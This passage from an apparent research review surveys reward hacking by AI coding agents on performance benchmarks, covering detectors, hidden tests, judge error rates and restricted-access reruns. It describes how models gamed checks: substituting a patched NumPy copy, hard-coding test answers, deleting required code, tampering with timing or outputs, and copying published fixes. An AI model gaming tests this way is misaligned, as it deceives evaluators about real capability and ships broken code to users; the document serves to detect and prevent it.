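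Shetty and Jain ran HackDetector on every GSO task that recent frontier models had attempted. They define the hack rate as the number of hacked tasks divided by all tasks, and report it at three levels of strictness.

| Attempts counted as hacks | Share of all attempts |
|---|---|
| All attempts that HackDetector judged to be hacks | 30% on average |
| Only those that also passed the correctness tests | 18%, and up to 30% for models such as o3 |
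| Only those that also reached 95% of the expert's speed | 1–5% |

The figure of 30% appears twice with different meanings. The post's headline claim is that up to 30% of a model's attempts are hacks that the correctness tests do not catch. That is the rate for the worst models, and the average is 18%.

The correctness tests stopped about 40% of the hacks, and the speed threshold stopped most of the rest. Shetty and Jain conclude that most hacks are crude tricks that fail a strict performance standard. This fits how GSO calculates its score, since a hack that speeds up only a few of a task's tests usually fails. But few legitimate patches reached the threshold at the time either, so the drop from 18% does not show that a pass is more trustworthy than a patch that only passes the correctness tests. How trustworthy a pass is depends on the share of passes that are hacks. If a model passes 7%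 of tasks, successful hacks on 1% of tasks would make up a seventh of its passes, and successful hacks on 5% would make up more than two thirds.

### How the leaderboard changed

The GSO leaderboard now has a "Hack-Adjusted" column, which penalises the hacks that HackDetector finds. When Shetty and Jain introduced it, o3 fell from second to sixth, Kimi K2 from fifth to tenth and Gemini 2.5 Pro from ninth to thirteenth. o3 had been first a few months earlier, in a summer update from GSO (2025).

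Many scores were close together, so these changes are less dramatic than they look. Stanford's AIMS Lab has collected the results that Shetty and colleagues published. In its July 2026 copy, Kimi K2 passed 5.0% of its recorded tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 passed 4.2%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 4.0% and GLM-4.5 3.2%. One task is worth about one percentage point, so a model could drop several places by losing one or two passes.

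The best models now score much higher. Claude Opus 4.5 was the first to reach 25%, according to a winter update from GSO (2025). In the Stanford copy, Claude Opus 4.7 has 44.1% and GPT-5.5 has 40.2%. Neither source labels its scores as hack-adjusted. If hack rates are still between 1% and 5%, hacks can explain only a small part of the progress since 2025. Removing them could still reverse the order of Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, which are only four tasks apart.

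### Three hacks and the tests that would catch them

The post describes several hacks in detail, and each shows what a further check would have to cover.

In one NumPy task, o3 had to speed up a function that finds which elements of one array also occur in another. It added a file that Python runs automatically at startup. The file removed the task's copy of NumPy from Python's library search path, then loaded and modified another copy already on the machine, so the benchmark timed that copy instead. A harness can catch this by checking which file Python loaded NumPy from. Since submitted code could falsify the result of that check, it is safer to leave no second copy on the machine and to delete any startup files the agent added.

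Claude Sonnet 4.5 used a subtler shortcut in a task from Hugging Face's Datasets library, which lets users select rows of a table by number. When the row numbers are consecutive, the library can copy the rows as one block, which is about 100 times faster than collecting them one at a time. Claude's patch tests whether the numbers are consecutive by checking only the first, middle and last, while the expert's patch checks the whole sequence.

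Suppose a user asks for rows 0, 1, 2, 7 and 4. The middle entry is 2 and the last is 4, just as they would be in a list of five consecutive numbers starting at 0. The patch therefore returns the block of rows 0 to 4, and the user gets row 3 instead of row 7 without any warning.

GSO's tests used consecutive, reversed and random row numbers. A reversed list fails the check on the last number, so the patch handles it correctly. A random list drawn from a million rows has about a one-in-a-trillion chance of meeting both conditions, so adding more random tests would not help. The missing test is a consecutive range with one number changed somewhere other than the start, middle or end. To think of it, a designer has to consider how a program might guess that a list is consecutive without checking every number.

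The third case involves Pydantic, a Python library that checks whether data have the right types. Pydantic lets programmers define a general template and create specific versions, such as one that holds integers. It registers each version under a name so that Python can pickle objects of that type, which means saving them to a file and loading them again later. The old code examined every function call in progress to find out where to register a version, which was slow. The project's developers suggested looking up only the relevant call. A Gemini model instead deleted the registration. This made creating a version much faster, but saving an object of that type now fails with an error.

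GSO's tests never saved such an object. A test that creates one, saves it, loads it and compares the result would catch the hack. The deleted code also checked whether two versions had the same name, which needs a separate test. In general, designers should list what the slow code does and test each behaviour, including those unrelated to the workload.

### Trajectory audits in PERFOPT-Bench

HackDetector's case file contains the agent's final patch but not the steps that led to it. Cui and colleagues also read trajectories, the full records of agents' messages, commands and edits. They ran seven agents once on each of PERFOPT-Bench's 12 tasks. Each agent combined a language model with a framework, the software that lets the model run commands and edit files.

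An automated screen flagged suspicious results. The researchers then compared hidden correctness tests, timing logs, the code and the agent's trajectory, and an expert decided borderline cases. The reviewer's instructions cover shortcuts such as altered tests, hard-coded random seeds and input sizes, intercepted timing functions, reduced workloads, and reliance on caches, temporary files or background processes.

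The audit lists seven shortcut cases. *PERFOPT-Bench and the Performance-Optimisation Gap* (Vaughan, 2026) matches the raw speedups to their tasks in three of those cases.

| Task | Agent | Shortcut | Raw speedup | Verified speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solver for sparse equations | Codex with GPT-5.5 | Produced the expected answers without the full computation | 492.8× | 13.1× |
| Embedded database | OpenCode with GPT-5.5 | Skipped behaviour the program should have | 107.9× | 1.2× |
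| Climate model | OpenCode with GPT-5.5 | Replaced a file that the build produces | 110× | None |

The verified speedups come from new runs under stricter task descriptions, so they measure what the agent achieved on a second attempt rather than how much of the first result was real. In the climate task, no valid result remained.

Two of the other four cases were in a text-processing task, where both GPT-5.5 agents synthesised answers and one also tampered with the output. Their verified speedups were 11.9× and 10.3×. In the third case, Codex with GPT-5.5 also skipped required behaviour in the database task. In the fourth, a Kimi K2.6 agent used the same shortcut as Codex on the equation solver.

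In the equation solver rerun, Codex with GPT-5.5 reached 13.1×, while the Kimi agent reached 0.99×, which is no improvement. These are single runs, but they suggest that the shortcut both agents had used concealed a large difference in what they could do without it.

Cui and colleagues report each agent's geometric mean speedup over its valid tasks. OpenCode with GPT-5.5 has a mean of 9.2× over 11 tasks, which would have been about 16× with the raw database and climate results. Leaving out the climate task treats the hack as missing data. Counting that task as a 1× speedup would have lowered the mean to about 7.6×. GSO's adjusted score is stricter because a detected hack lowers the model's result.

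The audit found seven cases in 84 runs, or about 8%, but Cui and colleagues do not present this as a measured rate. The audit began with extreme speedups, so it probably missed more modest hacks. Verified speedups in the benchmark went as high as 23.5×, so a faked 10× speedup would have looked ordinary. Six of the seven cases involved GPT-5.5, whose two agents made 24 of the 84 runs. The researchers found nothing comparable in the trajectories they examined from GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek-V4 Pro.

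They also suggest that finding a shortcut can be a sign of a capable agent that searches widely. But the Kimi agent found the shortcut on the equation solver and no honest speedup, which is a reason for caution. A benchmark would have to measure this kind of search separately to credit it.

### When is specialisation legitimate?

One agent in the audit studied how the final test program exercised the code, inferred the structure of the test, and rewrote the source to fit, without changing the test program itself. Cui and colleagues point out that this resembles profile-guided optimisation, a standard technique in which developers record how a program runs on typical inputs and then speed up the parts that matter most for those inputs.

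People use benchmark scores to predict how well an agent will optimise other programs, which is an argument against rewarding an agent for making a program faster only on the calculation being tested. Such a speedup can still save money for a company that runs the same calculation every night. But a speedup that depends on the test's random seed doesn't help predict how the agent will do on other programs, and it wouldn't help the company either once its data changed.

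Designers therefore have to decide which of these their benchmark measures and tell the agents. Shetty and colleagues take a middle position in GSO's instructions. They ask the agent to make a given script faster, but also to keep the code functionally equivalent, to avoid over-optimising for the script's specific inputs and to make "general performance improvements for the usage scenario shown". The agent still has to guess how broad that scenario is.

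Another hack in the post by Shetty and Jain shows how difficult this can be. The task was to speed up NumPy's exponential function for half-precision numbers. These numbers have 16 bits and can take only 65,536 different values, so GPT-5 calculated the exponential of each one in advance and looked up the answers in a table. Unlike a cache of the test's answers, this table covers every possible half-precision input. Lookup tables are also an established way to make programs faster.

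Shetty and Jain call the patch classic reward gaming, because it speeds up only the default half-precision case that some tests use and loses other normal behaviour of the function. The loss of behaviour is the stronger objection, because the patch replaces a built-in NumPy operation with an ordinary Python function, and other programs may rely on features that only the built-in operation has. The expert's patch also added special code for half precision, so the narrow range of inputs is less of a problem. If GPT-5 had placed the same table inside the built-in operation and kept all its features, reviewers could reasonably disagree about whether it was a hack.

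Cui and colleagues propose a criterion for such cases. An optimisation should still bring similar benefits if designers replace the benchmark's contents or hidden data with equivalent ones.

| Submission | Does the speedup survive equivalent new inputs? | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Hard-coded answers to the test | No | None, the criterion rejects it |
| Cached median | Only if the new workload also repeats its calls | Depends on how real callers behave |
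| Table of half-precision exponentials | Yes, for half-precision numbers | Lost features of the built-in function |
| Check of three row numbers | Yes | Wrong rows for some lists |
| Deleted registration in Pydantic | Yes | Saving objects fails |
| Substituted copy of NumPy | Yes | The task's own code never runs |

The criterion works well against overfitting to particular inputs, but it would not catch any of the three GSO hacks above on speed alone. Stopping them requires correctness tests or protection against tampering.

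Whether a cache passes also depends on what "equivalent" means. If designers replace the list in the median example but still call the function 100 times on the new one, the cached version is still about 100 times faster and passes. If they use a new list for every call, the cache gives no speedup. The designers' choice is therefore a claim about how real users call the function, and they need evidence for it, such as records of calls from real programs.

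Cui and colleagues also don't define how similar the benefit has to be across inputs. A program tuned to one input size may be 5× faster at that size and 3× faster at others, which is still a real improvement. The simplest solution is to calculate the score on new inputs drawn from a family that the task description defines. The program then scores 3×, and nobody has to decide whether the tuning was gaming.

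### How reliable are model judges?

Testing a judge requires submissions whose correct labels are known from another source. *EVILGENIE* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compares model judges with held-out tests and human review on 154 hard programming puzzles from LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of competition problems. Each agent works in a folder where it can read and edit the puzzle, the visible tests and the script that runs them. The researchers hold back 30% of each puzzle's tests, up to ten, without telling the agent.

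Gabor and colleagues ran three commercial coding agents: Codex with GPT-5, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4, and Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro. A person reviewed the 27 cases that the judges or automatic checks had marked as suspicious. They then counted how often each judge disagreed with the human labels across the 308 runs by Codex and Claude Code.

| Judge | False alarms, clear puzzles | Missed hacks, clear puzzles | False alarms, ambiguous puzzles | Missed hacks, ambiguous puzzles |
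|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 |

Gabor and colleagues conclude that judges are highly effective in clear cases. The low number of false alarms across hundreds of honest runs supports this. The evidence on missed hacks is much thinner, because Claude Code produced only three hacks on clear puzzles and Codex only one. A judge that catches half of all hacks would find all four about 6% of the time. Humans also reviewed only suspicious cases, apart from some spot checks, so a hack that escaped every method would count as an honest solution.

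#### Puzzles with faulty tests

Nine of the 154 puzzles were ambiguous, meaning the tests rejected some valid answers or contradicted the puzzle's description. The task in one is to find a pair of numbers that meet certain conditions. For the input 1, any positive integer followed by 1 is a valid answer. But the test accepts only 20250126 followed by 1, so an agent can hardly pass it without copying the expected answer.

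Codex hard-coded answers on four of the nine puzzles, Claude Code on three and Gemini CLI on two. On the other 145 puzzles, the three agents did so in at most 2.1% of runs. Whether hard-coding counts as a hack here is debatable, especially if the rest of the program solves the puzzle as described. A high hack rate can thus be partly the designers' fault, and repairing faulty tests may lower it without any change in the agents.

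The two hacks that GPT-5 missed as a judge were on puzzles with an incorrect test. GPT-5 did not see the tests, so code written to match a wrong answer looked like an honest mistake. HackDetector should make this error less often, because its case file includes the tests.

#### Held-out tests as a detector

Fourteen submissions passed the visible tests but failed a held-out one, which can be a sign of overfitting. Seven were hacks, and three were heuristics that handled some inputs properly and guessed the rest. The other four were honest attempts, of which three were too slow for a large input and one missed a special case.

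The held-out tests also missed cases. Three of Claude Code's heuristics passed every visible and hidden test because the puzzle's test inputs were poorly distributed. In other runs, Claude Code hard-coded a few answers and still failed the visible tests, so inspecting only passing submissions would miss these attempts. This hardly matters for a benchmark score, but it does matter for a study of how often agents try to cheat.

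Hack rates also depend heavily on whether heuristics count as hacks. Gabor and colleagues class them as undesirable behaviour but not as reward hacking. The GPT-5 judge labelled 4.5% of Claude Sonnet 4's runs as hacks, or 25.3% with heuristics included. Claude Sonnet 4.5's check of three row numbers looks much like a heuristic, yet Shetty and Jain count it as a hack. GSO's average of 30% is therefore not directly comparable with the low rates in EvilGenie.

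#### From puzzles to large codebases

Judging was easier in EvilGenie than it is in an optimisation benchmark, because a puzzle's solution is one short file and its description covers everything the program has to do. But to recognise the Pydantic hack, a judge has to know that the deleted code was needed to save objects. Gabor and colleagues expect judges to do worse on larger codebases and more complex goals. They cite ImpossibleBench, a study in which judges did substantially worse on SWE-bench, whose tasks come from real projects, than on LiveCodeBench.

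Submissions are also harder to judge when speed matters. Gabor and colleagues note that calculating frequent or difficult cases in advance is a legitimate optimisation that can look like hard-coding. A stored table of results is suspicious in a puzzle that only needs a correct answer, but it may be the best solution to an optimisation task.

EvilGenie also compares its results with METR's tests of GPT-5 on longer tasks in software and AI research. The GPT-5 judge in EvilGenie missed about 17% of hacks across all puzzles and raised false alarms on 1% of honest runs. METR's monitor missed the same share but raised false alarms on 4.6%. Only 2.3% of runs in METR's tests were hacks. In 1,000 such runs, a monitor with METR's error rates would correctly flag about 19 of 23 hacks and wrongly flag 45 honest runs. About 70% of its flags would be wrong, so people would have to check them before changing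 any scores.

With the same false-alarm rate, HackDetector would wrongly remove about two of Claude Opus 4.7's 45 passes from its adjusted GSO score if all 45 were legitimate. That loss is as large as some of the hack rates Shetty and Jain report at the 95% threshold. HackDetector's repeated votes may make it more accurate than METR's monitor, but without a published error rate, nobody can tell how much of a small adjustment is due to hacking.

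### What inspection misses

A judge that sees only the final patch cannot tell whether the agent copied the expert's published fix. Comparing the patch with the expert's makes a copy look better, and may penalise an honest agent that solves the problem in an unusual way. Trajectories help with both problems because they record what the agent searched for, which files it read and what it tried first.

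Some hacks remain hard to recognise even with the full record. Shetty and Jain expect better models to exploit tasks in subtler ways, which reviewers may notice only if they know the task and read the code carefully. They also found that what counts as a hack can be surprisingly ambiguous. More votes from the same judge do not settle disagreements about this, but having two people label the same patches independently would at least show how common they are.

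Designers can estimate how many hacks a detector misses by reading a random sample of the submissions it did not flag. If a reviewer reads 60 and finds no hacks, the rate among unflagged submissions is probably below 5%. Showing that it is below 1% takes about 300 submissions, again with no hacks found. At half an hour per submission, the smaller sample would take 30 hours to read and the larger one 150. Either estimate covers only hacks that the reviewer would recognise.

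## Experiments with hidden tests and restricted access

Reviewers can count only the hacks they recognise, but experiments with hidden tests can also detect the ones they miss. The agent tries to improve a score it can see, while a hidden evaluator measures the real goal. If only the visible score rises, the agent has made no progress on the real goal, whether or not anyone can explain how it raised the score. Other experiments restrict what the agent can look up and measure how far its score falls.

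### What a gap between two scores measures

In the median example, a hidden test that uses a new list for every call would produce a large gap for the cache and none for the better algorithm.

An agent can also produce a gap without cheating, through ordinary overfitting. Suppose it writes 200 equally fast versions of the median function, times each one once and submits the version with the best time. If the timings have a standard deviation of 3%, the winner will look about 8% faster than it is, and that advantage will vanish in the hidden test. Choosing the version that runs fastest on one list of test inputs has the same effect, because it wins partly through quirks of that list. A gap can also appear because the hidden tests are harder than the visible ones.

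Some hacks leave no gap between the two evaluators' results. If both evaluators use a clock that the hack has slowed, both record a false speedup, and a copy of the expert's patch is fast on any input. The gap can therefore overstate gaming in one experiment and understate it in another.

Gabor and colleagues found that hidden tests caught very little that a language model judge missed on EvilGenie's short puzzles. Hidden tests are more useful when a program is too large for a judge to follow.

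### Kernels that are faster only in isolation

*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, a study from the company Weco AI, used this design on agents that improve code over many rounds. The same team later reprinted the study as an appendix to *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a new benchmark.

The agents worked on 43 GPU kernel tasks from KernelBench. The visible score was the speedup of the new kernel on its own. The hidden evaluator put the kernel into a complete neural network and measured how fast the network trained. The agents also worked on ten problems from ALE-Bench, which ask for programs that find good solutions to tasks such as scheduling and packing. For these problems, the visible score came from a few test cases and the hidden score from the full set.

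The researchers tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5. Each run lasted 100 steps. At every step the agent edited the code, ran the visible test and used the result to choose which version to develop further.

The study defines two measures. The Hacking Rate is the share of optimisations in which the visible score improves on the baseline but the hidden score does not, or the hidden evaluation fails. The Hacking Gap is the visible improvement minus the hidden improvement, each as a fraction of the baseline. Four invented kernels show how the measures differ.

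| Kernel | Speedup on its own | Training speedup | Counts as a hack | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.8× | 1.1× | No | 0.70 |
| B | 1.5× | 1.0× | Yes | 0.50 |
| C | 1.3× | 0.95× | Yes | 0.35 |
| D | 0.9× | 0.9× | No | 0 |

The Hacking Rate is 50% and the average gap is about 0.39. Kernel A has the largest gap but does not count as a hack, because training did get faster.

Across all experiments, the Hacking Rate was 73.8% on KernelBench and 46.8% on ALE-Bench. The models rank differently by Hacking Rate than by average gap. When agents worked without extra safeguards, Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest rate on KernelBench, at 84.0%, but the smallest average gap, at 0.70. GPT-5.1-Codex had the lowest rate, at 70.5%, and the largest gap, at 0.96.

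The 73.8% is probably too high as an estimate of gaming. Suppose a kernel accounts for 5% of the time a network takes to train. Doubling the kernel's speed is a real improvement, but it raises training speed by only 2.6%, and timing noise of a few per cent can turn that into a measured slowdown. The study would then count a legitimate kernel as a hack. Other failures are probably better evidence of gaming. The paper lists tricks such as switching off the gradients a network needs to learn, which makes a kernel faster on its own but useless for training. Even this is clearly gaming only if the agent knew that the kernel was meant for training.

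Zhao and colleagues also found that the problem grew during the search. On KernelBench, the share of tasks with a visible gain exceeded the share with a real gain by 26.4 percentage points at step 10 and by 57.8 at step 100. They suggest that agents find most of the legitimate gains early and then increasingly select versions that exploit the visible test. They may be right, but part of the rise could be automatic, because a run can count as a hack only once it has a visible gain, and more runs reach one as the steps add up. The share of visible gains that were not real at each step would distinguish the two explanations.

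Hacking can decrease even when a system is selected on its score. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) describes a system that repeatedly rewrites the software around a language model and keeps the rewrites that earn a higher grade. When the researchers applied the same comparison of visible and real gains to a subset of KernelBench, which played no part in the grading, later agents hacked less than earlier ones. The experiment doesn't show which rewrites caused the change.

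### Asking agents to review their own search

The Weco study also tested a simple remedy called retrospection. The model reviews the versions it has tried, with their code changes and scores, and judges whether it has been exploiting the benchmark. If it flags exploitation, later prompts include a warning. The visible score and the way the agent selects versions stay the same.

The researchers compared five configurations. One had no review, three triggered a review at random after each step with different probabilities, and one triggered a review whenever the visible score reached a new best.

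| When the agent reviewed its search | Hacking Rate, KernelBench | Hacking Rate, ALE-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 78.5% | 44.1% |
| After 10% of steps | 81.6% | 39.8% |
| After 15% of steps | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| After 20% of steps | 79.9% | 53.6% |
| After each new best score | 59.1% | 64.8% |

It is hard to see why about 15 reviews per run would reduce hacking when 10 or 20 do not. Each KernelBench figure covers 387 runs if all the planned trials finished, so a 17-point drop is too large to be chance variation between independent runs. But the runs share the same 43 tasks and three models, so a few tasks with unusual results could shift the average substantially. The ALE-Bench figures are even weaker evidence because they cover only ten problems.

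Reviewing each new best score had the largest effect on both benchmarks, but in opposite directions, so a designer cannot assume that self-review will help on a new set of tasks.

### SpecBench and the problem of harder hidden tests

SpecBench applies the idea to programs that agents write from scratch. It scores programs by the share of tests they pass, not their speed, so its results are only indirectly relevant to optimisation. They are useful here because Zhao and colleagues also investigated what causes the gap.

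The benchmark has 30 tasks, from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The agent sees a written specification and a set of tests that each check one feature. The hidden tests combine those features. For a database, the visible tests check joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups separately, and a hidden test does all three in one query. The reward hacking gap is

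Δ = visible pass rate − hidden pass rate.

This is a different quantity from the Hacking Gap in the earlier study, which compares improvements over a baseline.

Agents based on each of the tested models passed nearly all the visible tests, but their scores on the hidden tests varied widely. The gap between visible and hidden scores grew with the length of the program. Its 90th percentile, which only the worst tenth of runs exceeded, rose by 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in code length (28 in the paper's abstract). Length is a rough predictor of the gap, with an R² of 0.21.

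The clearest hack was in a task to write a C compiler. An agent using OpenAI's Codex ran the visible test programs through a compiler already on the machine, then stored the results in a 2,900-line table. Its "compiler" recognised each test program and returned the stored output. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search procedure discarded the real compiler because the lookup table scored higher on the visible tests.

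Such cases were rare. In the database task, a typical agent wrote separate code for each feature, and the pieces could not share the information that a combined query needs. One such program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, a gap of 65 points. Zhao and colleagues say that this is not deliberate reward hacking, although their definition treats any positive gap as evidence that the agent gamed the visible score. "Hollow progress" would describe most of what SpecBench measures better than "hacking". It would also fit the finding that weaker models had larger gaps, since a weak model may be unable to build a database whose parts work together.

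One of the paper's case studies supports this reading. Claude Opus 4.6 had written a 186,000-line C compiler under human supervision for a different project with its own tests, so the compiler could not have gamed SpecBench's visible tests. It passed 97.8% of them but only 83.3% of the hidden ones, mainly because it accepted invalid programs that a C compiler should reject. About a fifth of the hidden tests check for this. A gap of 14.5 points on this task can therefore arise without any exposure to the visible tests. The median gap was 55 points for one group of agents that did optimise against them. Other benchmarks could use the same kind of control by scoring an independently written program on both sets of tests and using its gap as the baseline.

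Showing agents more demanding tests had mixed results. When Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combine features, the gap on the database task fell from 35 points to 9. On the C compiler task it rose by 25 points, and on several other tasks it barely changed. Better visible tests help when an agent can do the work but the original tests didn't require it, and help much less when the agent can't do the work.

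A small gap can also be misleading. Some compilers in the study had a gap of zero because they did not work at all, so reports need to give the hidden score alongside the gap.

### Checking what the agent did

In *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) used a second evaluator to assess behaviour as well as results. They gave 17 language models one session on each of 38 tasks. The agents could run a visible scorer as they worked, and their instructions neither asked them to cheat nor forbade it. Afterwards, the second evaluator read the complete trajectory, the submission and the results of automatic checks for whether the agent had read a file of held-out answers, changed the scorer or hard-coded an answer.

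The evaluator found hacks in 30.5% of attempts at open-ended research tasks, where the agent often produces the evidence for its own claims. In one of these tasks, every model that took part built its own evaluation and graded itself. The rate was 2.9% on tasks that require a specific working program or model. The scorer times some of these programs, so this group of tasks is closer to an optimisation benchmark.

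The 2.9% is far below the 73.8% that the Weco study reported for kernels, but the two studies used different models and tasks and defined hacks differently. The Weco study counts a kernel as a hack if it is faster on its own but doesn't speed up training, even if the agent made an honest attempt that overfitted. Huang and colleagues require evidence that the agent exploited the evaluation.

In later experiments, Huang and colleagues also reran submissions on held-out data and looked for a large difference between the visible and independent scores. Some exploits passed this check, so the researchers also examined how each submission worked.

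### Accelerate Bench's private verifier

A benchmark can also base its score on hidden tests, so gains that don't show up in them earn nothing. Liu and colleagues built Accelerate Bench this way. Its 32 tasks come from scientific applications and student supercomputing competitions, in areas such as molecular simulation, weather models and genetics. The agent has eight hours to make a working program faster, and may change its source code, build settings and libraries.

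During that time the agent can call a public test as often as it likes. The test rebuilds the program, runs it on usually two inputs and reports whether the outputs are correct and how long the run took, but the agent cannot see the checking code. A private verifier then rebuilds the final version and runs it on usually four inputs. In most tasks, these include the public inputs and others that are often larger or newly generated for each evaluation. In a simulation of air flowing around a wing, for example, the private inputs use other air speeds and wing angles. Only the private result counts towards the score, which is based on the fraction of runtime saved.

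The timer covers the whole workflow. In a text generation task, the program has to load a language model, generate text, save its state and resume from that state in a new process. An agent that speeds up one calculation gains only in proportion to that calculation's share of the total time. A program that skips saving or resuming fails the correctness checks.

Liu and colleagues did not derive the tasks from commits, so no published reference patch solves a task outright. However, the benchmark uses a 2017 version of the molecular simulation program LAMMPS and a 2020 release of GROMACS, so an agent with internet access could look for optimisations in later versions. The verifier runs without network access, which stops the submitted program from fetching anything, but the program may still contain code the agent copied earlier.

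#### Fourteen controls on two tasks

Liu and colleagues tested the verifier with 14 prepared programs. Four were unchanged, two contained legitimate changes and eight were deliberately invalid. The verifier accepted the six valid programs and rejected the other eight, each for its planted fault.

Four of the invalid programs were for a task that requires solving a large system of equations twice, with different data. One left out the second solution, one returned values that were not numbers, one stopped after a single round of calculation and one reused the wrong solution. The other four were for the text generation task. One of them skipped a generation step and another resumed from the wrong place. These four had all passed an older set of tests that checked only one component of the program, which is good evidence for checking the complete workflow.

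The controls cover only two of the 32 tasks, and Liu and colleagues say they do not estimate how often the verifier accepts invalid programs across the benchmark. Even if the eight controls were a random sample of possible hacks, a verifier that missed 30% of hacks would reject all eight about 6% of the time. All eight were programs that do the wrong computation, and none was written to interfere with the clock, recognise the test inputs or reuse results from an earlier run, the hacks that have caused the most trouble in other optimisation benchmarks.

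#### Why version 1.1 replaced version 1.0

After the first experiments, Liu and colleagues compared every task description with its verifier, and former competition finalists reviewed the descriptions again. The team then rewrote all 32 descriptions and fixed several problems in verification, timing and the software environment. Each description now states what the timer covers, how much numerical error is allowed and what leads to rejection.

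They don't attribute the revision to agents exploiting the first version. They describe the individual changes only in separate release notes, so their account doesn't show whether any of the verification problems had let invalid programs pass. The paper's analysis of 480 runs on version 1.0 would not have produced a hack rate either, because it had no label for an exploit. A language model labelled each final program with up to fifteen kinds of optimisation and one kind of repair. A program that stores computed values would be labelled as an optimisation whether or not the cache was legitimate.

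#### What the scores reward

On version 1.1, 472 of the 512 submissions from 16 agents were correct, so agents differed mainly in how much speed they gained. Claude Sonnet 5.5 led with a score of 67.4%, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 59.4% and GPT-6.1 Sol with 49.2%. Three of the Opus runs counted as failures because the provider's safety system stopped them.

Private inputs can't correct for a slow baseline. Liu and colleagues tried standard build and runtime settings on each task without touching the source code. This made GROMACS 2.23× faster, because its default settings leave out the processor's vector instructions, which handle several numbers at once. GPT-6 Astra reached 2.18× to 2.21× in its three runs on the same task, so an agent that changed one build option could have done as well. No other task gained more than 1.25× this way, and using the tuned programs as baselines lowered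 the agents' scores by only 0.5 to 2.4 percentage points.

The private inputs also share whatever structure the task description fixes. The task with two systems of equations uses a regular three-dimensional grid. The supplied program approaches the solution in many small steps, but equations on such a regular grid can also be solved directly. In the earlier version, most agents cut the runtime by 97% or more. Liu and colleagues wrote a direct solver that was 21 to 22 times faster than the baseline, and one agent's program was about 26 times faster. The researchers regard finding such structure as part of the task. But a user with irregular equations would gain nothing from such a solver, and testing on new data for the same grid cannot reveal this.

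### Looking up the published answer

Hidden inputs do not catch copied solutions. To measure copying, researchers have to read trajectories or cut off the agent's access.

Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes tests by Cursor, a company that sells a coding tool and trains its own models. The tests used SWE-bench Pro, the set of bug fixes and new features that OpenAI audited. A language model reviewed 731 trajectories from Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest reasoning setting, without being shown which attempts had passed. It classified 63% of the successful attempts as having retrieved the fix rather than worked it out. In 57% of all trajectories the agent had found the fix on the public web, and in 9% it had found it in the project's version history.

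Cursor then ran the benchmark again with both routes restricted. Before each task, the new set-up replaced the version history with a single commit. It also blocked internet access except to an approved list of package registries, the sites from which programs download libraries.

| Model | SWE-bench Pro, open access | SWE-bench Pro, restricted | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (max) | 87.1% | 73.0% | 14.1 |
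| Composer 2.5 | 74.7% | 54.0% | 20.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Not given | Not given | Under 1 |

Retrieved fixes accounted for 63% of Opus 4.8's original score of 87.1%, or about 55 points. If the model had been unable to solve any of those tasks itself, its score would have fallen to about 32%. It fell only to 73%, so the model apparently solved about three quarters of them in some other way. Agents often look up answers they could have worked out, so the share of retrieved answers overstates how much retrieval inflates the score.

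The 14-point drop is also an imperfect measure of inflation. It may include tasks the agent failed because it could no longer read ordinary documentation. The restricted score may still include fixes that the model reproduced from its training data or found in a newer release of the library on a package registry.

Restricting access also changed the models' ranking. Jain lists 18 combinations of model and reasoning effort on SWE-bench Multilingual, a related benchmark covering several programming languages. Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from ninth to last. Claude Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning effort rose from 15th to eighth, because its score hardly changed.

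#### Why blocking access is only a partial fix

The AI company Poolside came across the same problem during training. One of its models gained about 20% on SWE-bench Pro over a weekend, reaching a score that would have put it first on the leaderboard. Its scores on other benchmarks did not jump similarly. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* (Adams, Patankar and Martin, 2026) reports that the model had been finding fixes in the version history.

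After Poolside removed the later history, agents went to the projects' pages on GitHub. Blocking GitHub was awkward because the benchmark needed it to install software and agents had legitimate reasons to read other libraries' code. With GitHub blocked, agents tried web archives, another code hosting site and package registries, sometimes without success. Some tasks, such as one that starts from an online video, also require internet access.

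Adams and colleagues then added a sentence to the prompt that forbade copying solutions from the web or the version history. In early tests this reduced the hacking but didn't stop it. An explicit rule makes it fairer to score a copied solution as a failure, because the agent has been told not to copy. Some cases are still unclear, though. One agent that had to write a program to render images found a small, well-known renderer on its creator's website and used it as inspiration without copying it directly, as human programmers often do.

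Earlier models seem to have looked up answers much less often. CAISI, the centre at NIST that evaluates AI agents, searched its older records from SWE-bench Verified, where agents had internet access. Among 498 tasks, it found two that o3 had solved by reading a newer version of the code, and none for GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 or two other models. CAISI warns that its search tool may have missed cases. The Opus 4.8 results also come from a different benchmark with different prompts, so comparing them with CAISI's cannot establish how fast the behaviour has grown. Cursor's comparison of Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.8 is better evidence of growth, because both models were tested on the same tasks under the same two conditions. Jain found no similar increase in GPT models.

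#### What this means for optimisation tasks from public commits

GSO, SWE-Perf and SWE-fficiency all take their tasks from improvements that experts have already published. An agent can copy one of these even without finding the expert's commit, because once the project releases a new version, anyone can install the package that contains the faster code. Deleting the version history and blocking the web, as Cursor did, doesn't prevent this if the agent can still reach the package registry. A private copy of the registry that offers only releases older than the expert's commit would prevent it and still let the agent install what it needs.

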